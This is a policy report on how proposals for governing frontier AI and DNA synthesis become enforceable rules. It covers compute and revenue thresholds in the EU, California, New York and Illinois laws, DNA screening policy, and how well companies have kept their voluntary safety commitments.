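# Turning governance proposals for frontier AI and biotechnology into enforceable rules

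## What separates a proposal from an enforceable rule

Governments, companies and research groups have proposed many measures to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and of biotechnology, including safety standards, audits, licences, checks by suppliers and agreements between states. Some already operate with inspectors and penalties, while others exist only as text. An enforceable regime places a binding duty on identified parties and empowers an authority to check whether they comply and impose a consequence if they do not. ARI, a US advocacy group, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that most proposals for governing advanced AI start from principles, and that principles alone seldom make useful legislative text.

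### The technologies

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose models are built to do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising a contract or explaining a laboratory method. That breadth makes them valuable but hard to confine to harmless work. Anthropic, a US developer, announced that its Mythos 5 model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system, according to FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic’s Mythos as a law enforcement challenge*. A software company could use such a discovery to repair the flaw, but a criminal could use it to break in.

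Custom DNA synthesis is the manufacture of genetic material to order. *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a paper by the staff of NSCEB, a US commission on biotechnology, describes how an order usually proceeds. A researcher designs a sequence and sends it to a company. The company or a contractor may check both the sequence and the researcher, a step specialists call synthesis screening. The company then either makes and ships the molecule or refuses the order and perhaps alerts the authorities. A sequence of concern is one that calls for extra checks because it could contribute to serious harm.

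According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), roughly 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. Their products go into cancer treatments, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built a synthetic Ebola virus to test medicines faster. The same service could supply an attacker. In 2002, microbiologists built the poliovirus genome from scratch for $300,000, and IFP estimates that the equivalent material now costs less than $1,000. IFP acknowledges that no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the argument for screening is based on what has become feasible.

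Gain-of-function research, the most disputed branch of pathogen research, alters a microbe, typically a virus, so that it acquires new or stronger abilities. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) explains that such experiments can show how pathogens interact with people and help to prepare countermeasures before a pandemic. It also describes how ordinary laboratory accidents are. In 2016 a graduate student at Washington University pricked her finger while working on a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and reported it only after she fell ill and was diagnosed. With a pathogen that spreads easily between people, the same accident could start an outbreak.

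Frontier models, DNA synthesis and pathogen research are all dual-use technologies, meaning that they have large legitimate uses but people can also use them to cause serious harm. They increasingly overlap. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, the head of a synthetic-DNA company, warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but evades detection by databases of known threats.

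### Instruments, from promise to treaty

The least binding instrument is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, have agreed to screen orders under a common protocol, an arrangement that Gammack calls useful but "largely an honor system". Governments also make non-binding requests. In its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), the British science ministry (DSIT) tells DNA suppliers what they "should" do. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) reports that a US executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for engaging with AI developers before they release new models, with no licence or clearance required.

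A technical standard is a written specification, usually from a standards body, for checking a product or process. For example, ISO 20688-2:2024 is an international standard for DNA synthesis. Compliance with a standard is voluntary unless a contract, grant or statute requires it.

A funding condition makes government money depend on conduct. In July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes this as work that could significantly harm society by, for example, making a biological agent more transmissible. The threat of losing a grant does not affect institutions that take no federal money.

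A statutory duty applies to everyone in the class a legislature defines, whether or not they want anything from the state. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's online archive, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A licence is permission that someone must obtain before starting an activity and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. British law, for example, forbids anyone to keep certain animal pathogens without one. A company under a statutory duty can often act first and answer for it later, but a company that needs a licence has to wait until it is granted. A government may also require permission in practice without calling it a licence. In the same month that the executive order avoided licensing, the administration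 in effect limited where Anthropic could offer its Mythos-class models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, which ARI describes as a de facto licensing scheme.

A treaty binds states, and it reaches companies and laboratories through national law. In Britain, for example, the prison terms for making biological weapons come from an act of Parliament, not directly from the Biological Weapons Convention. Treaties come last in this list because of their legal rank, but in practice a treaty with weak verification can constrain a laboratory less than a grant condition does.

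### Six questions and four stages

How a measure will work depends on more than the type of instrument. The table below answers six questions that cover the rest for the DNA screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026, which is a funding condition. The answers follow *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, and a nucleotide is one letter of the genetic code.

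| Question | Answer in the US DNA screening policy |
|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life-sciences funding |
| What brings them under it? | Taking the money, then buying synthetic DNA or RNA or a benchtop machine that makes it |
| What exactly must they do? | Buy only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years |
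| Who can check, and with what access? | NIST, which verifies screening tools and stages mock attacks on tools and suppliers |
| What follows a breach? | Loss of funding, up to five years without eligibility, and exposure under the law against defrauding the government |
| Who pays for the regime and updates it? | NIST writes the standards "subject to the availability of funding"; the policy calls for a review at least every four years |

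The table shows the policy's weak points. The first row does not cover privately funded laboratories. In the last row, the government has given NIST a large task without securing the money for it, a worry that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy raises in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

Measures also differ in how far they have been implemented. A measure is proposed when someone has published it or introduced it as a bill. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, is still at this stage. It would extend DNA screening to suppliers regardless of who their customers are, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A measure is adopted once a body with the power to do so has approved it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI developers, in December 2025,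 but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) notes that the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act in November 2026 and was still recruiting its lawyers.

A rule is in force when its duty applies now, as SB 53's has since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A rule is used when an authority has checked or sanctioned at least one real party under it. US export controls reached this stage for AI models in June 2026, when the government applied them to Mythos 5. It lifted them after reviewing the model's guardrails with Anthropic. State attorneys general have also sued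 AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, though they have generally relied on broad consumer protection law, according to Legal 500.

A measure can be days from taking effect and still lack a working mechanism. A US standard was to require DNA suppliers to screen sequences by what they do rather than by their resemblance to listed ones. Eleven days before it was due to take effect, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out that the promised guidance for applying it had not appeared.

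### One sentence, rewritten

Consider a sentence of the sort that appears in many statements of principle:

> Developers should not release models that help people make pathogens.

Few people would object to a proposal that says what "developers should" do, but no authority could enforce it. "Should" creates no duty, so the rule has to say "must". It also has to define "developers", which could mean Google or a student who adjusts a free model on a laptop. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A drafter who borrows that threshold exempts universities and small firms, including any small firm with a dangerous model. California's legislators knowingly accepted this gap, since their findings state that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further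 legislation.

"Models" needs a test that a company can apply before it starts work. In California, a model qualifies if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is fairly simple to apply but only loosely tied to danger. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, therefore suggests that regulators could also include models between 10^24 and 10^26 operations case by case, which would cover more models but leave companies less sure whether theirs qualify. "Release" is also imprecise. SB 53 instead uses "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under that definition, the ban would not cover a company's internal use of its model.

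The hardest phrase to define is "help people make pathogens", because it also describes a textbook or a model that assists a vaccine laboratory. Companies have struggled with the same problem in their own safety frameworks. Ayobami criticises Meta's for relying on "significant uplift" and "uniquely enable", terms that two evaluators could apply differently to the same model. California's legislators settled on "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon, tied to a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. A California Assembly committee analysis lists several exemptions among the changes to the bill, including one for information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. This exemption protects ordinary teaching, but it leaves room for dispute about a model that gathers scattered public facts into one workable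 plan.

Even "expert-level" is a matter of judgement until someone specifies a test for it. The drafter can ban the outcome, in which case the authority must prove, perhaps after an attack, that the model gave expert-level help. Or the drafter can require the developer to run a named test and withhold the model if it scores above a set limit. Officials can more easily check whether a developer followed a procedure, but a dangerous model may pass a poor test. Under SB 53, large developers define their own thresholds and must then follow what they wrote. ARI objects that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

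Checking compliance requires deciding how much access officials get. Under SB 53, the state sees mainly what developers publish or report, and developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish. Officials who receive the model itself before release can repeat the test, but this causes delay and puts the developer's secrets at some risk. They also need the staff to run the test. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), lawmakers are likely to ask how recent departures and leadership changes have affected the capacity and independence of CAISI, the US government's AI testing body.

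SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. An order to withdraw the model would be a heavier penalty, but it would also cut off every lawful customer and would come too late if people had already downloaded copies.

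An enforceable rule also needs funding and a way to be updated. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, but the legislature decides whether to make them. An agency that could change the numbers in those definitions itself would act faster but answer less directly to voters. A fee on developers would give that agency a steady income but tie its funding to the firms it supervises. In her review of DNA screening policy, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) counts regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its regulator, among the main challenges.

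One set of answers produces this text, which is an illustration and not the law of any state:

> A company that has trained an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must run the Authority's published biological-weapons test on that model. At least 30 days before making the model available to outside users, the company must give the Authority the results and enough access to repeat the test. It must not make the model available while the score, with safeguards in place, exceeds the published limit. The Authority may fine a company that breaks this rule up to 2 per cent of yearly revenue and may order it to withdraw the model. Companies under this rule pay the Authority's costs through an annual fee, and the Authority reviews the test, the limit and the computing threshold every year.

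The original ten words are now five sentences, and each addition gives opponents something specific to object to. The rule is still a statutory duty, but it would be a licensing requirement if the company had to wait for the Authority's approval rather than just 30 days.

### Two cautions

A rule can answer all six questions and still be a bad rule. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the November DNA policy but notes, in the report by 王, that its 50-nucleotide minimum can be evaded and that it will create a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers. NSCEB warned in 2024 that a purely American mandate could drive customers and suppliers to countries without one. For AI, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any intervention to avoid penalising the more cautious developers and to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that a few companies could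 use to their advantage. These are predictions rather than findings, and at least one case is evidence against the prediction about relocation. IFP spoke to a German DNA supplier that was not bound by any American rule but adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

Measures without legal force can also change behaviour, and they gave lawmakers much of the content of later rules. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that private firms developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s. The US government made screening a grant condition much later, in the framework described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. AI developers likewise published safety frameworks before any statute required them, and Brookings' *What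 is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as an attempt to let the public enforce those commitments.

Companies are less likely to keep a voluntary promise when doing so takes extra money or time. Ayobami notes that Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the accompanying safety documentation, despite having committed to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. A DNA supplier that skips screening may win orders from a competitor whose screening causes delays. IFP's modelling suggests that raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent barely hinders a determined buyer, who can go elsewhere, and that protection improves quickly only once the share passes 50 to 60 per cent. Those figures depend on IFP's assumptions about how attackers behave, but IFP judges that two decades of voluntary screening have not produced the coverage needed.

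## Deciding which AI developers and models a rule covers

The sample rule in the previous section had two thresholds, one for the computation used to train a model and one for the company's revenue. Each is a trigger, a measurable fact that brings a company or model under a rule. Legislators can also base a trigger on a model's tested capability or on how someone uses it. All four triggers depend on information that the regulator does not have at the start, and a firm can avoid any of them without becoming safer.

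| Trigger | What someone must measure | Who holds the information | How a firm can stay outside without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training | The developer and, in part, the owner of the data centre | Reach the same capability with less training |
| Company revenue | Gross yearly revenue of the corporate group | The company, its auditors and the tax authorities | Spend investors' money on training and sell little |
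| Measured capability | Scores on agreed tests | The developer, until outsiders get access | Test the model carelessly, or without the tools that real users have |
| Type of use | What the model does in practice, and for whom | The company that deploys it and its customers | Sell it for an unlisted purpose and let customers repurpose it |

Of the possible triggers for a rule, a model's capability is the most closely tied to the danger. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it on criteria such as its size and training data, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. But nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, so a developer may finish training before learning whether the rule applies.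 The EU's capability threshold also rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that once met it may soon fall behind while remaining just as able to help someone grow a virus.

A use trigger suits products with a fixed task, such as software that ranks job applicants. The EU's separate duties for high-risk AI systems work this way. A use trigger suits general-purpose models less well, because a person who wants help with a pathogen is unlikely to state that purpose, and the developer of a downloadable model never sees users' questions.

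Most lawmakers have therefore started with compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but prefers it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can calculate fairly easily.

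### The thresholds in four laws

The figures below come from ai-act-law.eu's copy of Article 51 of the EU AI Act, AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The Illinois text is the engrossed bill, which predates the governor's signature, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same thresholds for the signed act.

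| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Effect of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Compute makes the company a "frontier developer"; revenue as well makes it a "large" one, with heavier duties |
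| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California, but academic research at the state's universities is exempt |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |

The EU also has a lower tier for general-purpose models, with lighter documentation duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding and allow exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't count if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still count.

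### Estimating training compute

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

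Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is above the EU threshold and below the American one. In Europe, its developer would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it would not be a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois, whatever its revenue. A model of the same size would have to be trained on just over 33 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations.

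Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N in the formula should then include only the active ones. Training a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on the same data would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the EU threshold. An outsider who knew only the total parameter count would overestimate the compute twentyfold.

The formula also leaves out later training. The three state laws count the computation used for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. If the developer of the model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 operations used another 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.05 × 10^26 would bring the developer under the state laws.

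A second method estimates compute from the hardware. If 20,000 chips each completed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they would need about 65 days for 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector would need access to a data centre's records to compare them with that figure. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies do not necessarily disclose, or even track, the exact compute they use.

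In the EU, providers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the 10^25 compute threshold or they expect it to, and must explain how they estimated the figure, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers and fine those that give misleading answers, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). California has no comparable requirement to report compute.

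### What a compute threshold misses

Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but compute is becoming a less reliable predictor of danger. This is partly because training keeps getting more efficient, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

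Developers can also improve results by using more inference, the computation a model performs when it answers. They can let the model reason for longer, or have it generate a hundred answers and keep the best. None of the four laws counts inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10^24 in one that uses more inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a reduction of that size would take a model from the American threshold to well below the European one. Adding inference to the count would be awkward, because much of it depends on what customers do after release.

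In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model can inherit much of the large one's ability while its own training stays far below any threshold. The first version of New York's RAISE Act addressed this by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended act has no such clause.

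Specialised biological models are the clearest gap. Epoch AI's public list, *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, reports that a search for biology models above 10^25 FLOP found none. A model trained only on protein or gene sequences would probably fall outside the laws even if it used more compute than that. The state laws cover only models with broad training data and general output, and the EU guidelines apply to models that produce language, images or video. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that small models trained on small datasets can lead in a particular capability. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. To cover such models, a legislature would need a similarly low threshold or a rule about the training data itself.

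Compute still works as a first filter if officials can add dangerous models below the threshold and exempt harmless ones above it. The EU AI Act comes closest to this, since its threshold creates only a presumption that a provider may contest, and the Commission can designate other models. The state laws give officials no equivalent power to designate models.

### How many models cross

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and mentions another 22 that might have been. Only nine of the 33 estimates are labeled "high-precision". Where developers had published too little, Epoch often inferred compute from test scores. When Epoch checked this method against known cases, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the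 EU threshold. A regulator who relied on public information would make the same kind of mistake.

Epoch had found at least 201 models that met the lower EU threshold of 10^23 and another 126 that possibly did, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not?*. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first known model above 10^26, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

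The evidence for 2026 is less systematic. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number above 10^26 at "a handful". In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold in the coming months.

Forecasts from spring 2025 predict rapid growth in the number of large models, but the ranges are wide. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across scenarios) and 235 by 2030 (61 to 528). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives medians of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch counts a base model and the versions developed from it as one model, so a regulator who treated each version separately would have more to supervise.

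Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models covered, but it would also exempt more capable models, since more efficient training keeps increasing what models below the threshold can do. A relative threshold, set as a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run, might keep the number steadier. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 notable models a year would use more than a tenth of that compute by 2030. But a company would then need to know how much compute its competitors had used to find out whether the rule applied to it, and a rival's larger run could suddenly exempt it.

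### Covering the company instead

The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers, which is one argument for regulating the company instead of the model. A regulator could supervise a dozen firms more easily than hundreds of models, and a company-wide duty could cover everything a firm does, including distilled models, internal experiments and the security of its data centres. A firm could not escape the rule by dividing its work among several smaller models or by relying more on inference. Officials can also use the firm's accounts as evidence, which auditors have already checked.

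The main objection is that a company's size is a poor measure of the danger it poses. A retailer with huge revenue may train no models, while a well-funded laboratory may train a very capable one before it has a product to sell. The state laws impose their heaviest duties only on companies that both train frontier models and have high revenue, which excludes the retailer but leaves the laboratory with only the lighter duties. The laws also use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer whose revenue passes $500 million in March avoids the heaviest duties until the following January.

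New York's original act had a better test for a laboratory that spends heavily but earns little. It defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to A&O Shearman. The amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the change narrowed the group. A company that spends $2 billion on training and earns nothing would no longer count as a large developer, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* judges that both versions cover the most advanced developers. Matching California also means that companies don't have to work with a second set of definitions.

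Spending on AI development would be a better trigger than revenue for covering a company, because it tracks the activity that creates the risk. It would still require an agreed accounting rule for shared staff, rented chips and free computing from an investor. A company-wide rule also needs some model-level criteria to determine which of the company's models need testing.

### Modified, open-weight and internal models

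Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, and smaller changes are judged case by case, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For the model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

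Few modifiers will get near that figure, since fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that modifiers who cross it need to document only their own changes, unless the model poses systemic risk, in which case they owe the full set of duties. The rule spares small firms a great deal of paperwork, but someone who removes a model's safeguards with little compute may not trigger the presumption.

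In New York, companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rule is less clear for companies that do substantial further training. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25. The combined 1.1 × 10^26 appears to make the further-trained model a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But the California and New York definitions of a frontier developer refer to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used enough. On that reading, a frontier model could exist without a frontier developer. New York and Illinois define a person to include a group acting in concert,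 which would cover two companies that planned the split but not a company that downloaded an unrelated company's model.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The EU exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties if they meet conditions on licensing, public access to the parameters and not charging for the model. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The state laws have no exemption for open weights. They define deployment to include making a model available for modification or copying, so publishing the parameters counts as deployment. These rules bind the original developer at release but do little about later users, who may be numerous, anonymous and far below every threshold.

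A company can also keep its most capable model for its own staff. Under the state laws, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a large enough training run, whether or not it releases the model, and large developers must report on the risks of internal use. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a model that a company trains and runs entirely outside New York for its own staff may not be covered.

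The EU's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This requirement gives officials early warning of a future product, but it is less certain to cover a model that the company never intends to sell.

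### How the numbers change

Officials can change a number in guidance quickly. The European Commission opened its consultation on the guidelines on 22 April 2025 with a draft threshold of 10^22 for general-purpose models (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). On 18 July, it published a final threshold of 10^23. It raised the threshold because the smaller models among its examples were non-commercial research projects that it had not meant to cover.

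The 10^25 threshold is in the act itself, but the Commission can amend it by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission has been slow to use this power. An internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the figure, which dated from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to making one. *Beyond Training* still gave 10^25 as the threshold in September.

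In the American states, changing the thresholds appears to require a new statute. This can be fast when the governor and legislators already agree, as they did in New York. The amendment that replaced the spending test was introduced on 6 January 2026 and became law 80 days later, on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But the act will take effect in January 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature first voted on it in June 2025.

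Regular reviews of the definitions start later still. California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and officials must consider whether a company can tell before training that it is covered and whether outsiders can verify the answer. New York's are due in 2028, and Illinois's would be due in 2029 under the engrossed bill. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 21-fold over the two years between the California and Illinois reviews.

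## Getting voluntary commitments kept

Legislators can take years to decide who a law covers, and in the meantime governments have repeatedly asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. No authority can punish a company just for breaking one, so the company needs some other reason to keep it.

### What holds a company to its word

Publicity is the most obvious pressure. A company that breaks a public promise risks its reputation, but only if someone notices. Outsiders can easily tell when a promised report has not appeared, but they can rarely tell whether too many people have access to an unreleased model. Employees can see this, and can object or leave for a competitor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when reputation affects their hiring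 or dealings with regulators.

Companies also face pressure from competitors. Once one company publishes detailed safety thresholds, others find it harder to argue that doing so is impractical. But when its rivals relax their safeguards, a company has a reason to relax its own.

Customers can turn a promise into a condition of sale. When the White House revamped the government website America.gov in September 2026, it required the programme to have a zero-data-retention policy, and bidders must prepare to comply, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A government could demand safety tests in the same way, though only from companies that want its business. The German DNA supplier that adopted better screening for the sake of its grant-funded customers was responding to similar pressure.

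A company may also keep its promises so that legislators see no need for a law, but this requires a credible threat of legislation. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Congress may be more willing to legislate, since WilmerHale expects AI to top the congressional agenda in January 2027, after Democratic victories in the midterm elections.

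### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to look for dangers in their own models by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the parameters a thief would need to run a copy) and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments covered marking AI-generated audio and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI on major social problems.

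The promises covered few models at first. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Read literally, these terms allowed a company to sign without promising anything about the models it already sold.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on the eight commitments. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

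| Promise | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither passed automatically; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% | Nine of the 16 companies passed |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
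| Share information with governments | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, through agreements giving a US government institute access to their models |

The figure for model weights comes from the paper's abstract. The results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the scores reported for individual companies are too low to produce that average.

Companies did best where a promise suited their business. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models, but only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from insiders. The study measured how far outsiders could confirm that companies had kept their promises, and they could not do so for nearly half of the indicators. A company that scored zero for security may still have had good security, because companies had not promised to publish evidence of it and publishing too much could help a thief.

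Wang and colleagues also could not establish whether the promises changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also outscored the next eight, and Wang and colleagues suspect this was because the first seven's business practices fitted the commitments better.

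The commitments also depended on continued interest from the White House. After Donald Trump's election in November 2024, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises to the Biden administration. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Trump's administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' commitments in place.

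### The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

Companies made more demanding commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain what they would do if a model reached them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

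Each company was to publish its approach in a safety framework. Companies chose their own thresholds, so the strength of each promise depended on what the company wrote. Twelve frameworks had appeared by late 2025, none from the three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight companies that failed to publish, while Stelling and colleagues name six, including France's Mistral.

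Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best provisions of all 12 |
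|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
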